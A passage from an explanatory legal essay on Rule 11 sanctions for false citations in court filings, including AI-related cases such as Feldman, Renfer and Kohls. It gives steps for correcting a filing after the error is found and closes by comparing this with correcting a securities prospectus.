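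The third proposal would abolish the safe harbour for non-existent authorities, so withdrawing them would affect only the size of the penalty. Rodriguez compares the 21-day wait to a gag order on the opponent. That seems exaggerated, because the rule delays only the motion, and MacMull was able to write to the judge four days after his first email to Feldman. The safe harbour also gives a filer a strong reason to withdraw a false citation quickly. Shortening it to a few days would keep most of that incentive, because looking up a case doesn't take three weeks.

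Finally, judges could award the opponent's fees even when they act on their own initiative. In a 2005 survey that Rodriguez cites, 55% of federal trial judges thought Rule 11 should both deter and compensate. The main danger is that fee awards give lawyers a reason to fight over sanctions. This happened so often in the 1980s that the rulemakers cut back fee awards in 1993. The size of an award also depends more on the opponent's bills than on the signer's fault, though a judge can refuse to award fees for more hours than the false citations reasonably required. This proposal still seems the most useful of the four, because it is the only one that makes the signer bear the opponent's losses.

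### Correcting a document after filing

A lawyer who finds a false citation after filing has to correct it. New York State Bar Association's *New York State Law Digest* (2026) quotes the professional rule, under which a lawyer must not knowingly "fail to correct a false statement of material fact or law" made earlier to the court. The cases suggest the following steps:

1. Stop relying on the passage, both in writing and at hearings.
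2. Tell the opponent and the court, preferably within a day or two, even if the full review will take longer.
3. Check everything else in the filing, because errors tend to cluster.
4. List each error beside the correct source, and withdraw any point that no source supports.
5. Explain how the errors arose, including any use of AI.
6. Ask permission to file a corrected version, and have somebody else check it first.
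7. Tell the client, and offer to pay for the work the errors caused the opponent.

People are most tempted to skip the explanation. Renfer offered the court a clean replacement brief but said only that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and his silence about AI later counted against him. A father and daughter in Connecticut also tried to correct a brief without disclosing why. They largely escaped sanctions, according to *Judge Declines Sanctions After Lawyer Swears Off Future AI Use* (Mealey's, 2026), but the father had to swear off AI and both enrolled in training. Waiting is also risky because a judge can refuse the replacement. Failla did not let Feldman substitute a new brief, and the judge in *Kohls* did not accept a corrected declaration from Hancock.

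Correcting a prospectus protects the company less. If the company finds the error before the registration statement takes effect, it can amend the document and owe nothing. If it finds the error later, it should stop selling and publish a correction, which protects new buyers. But people who have already bought keep their claims, and the correction may itself cause the price drop they sue over. Managers may therefore be tempted to say nothing, even though every further sale could add another buyer with a claim, and hiding a known error can turn an innocent misstatement into fraud.
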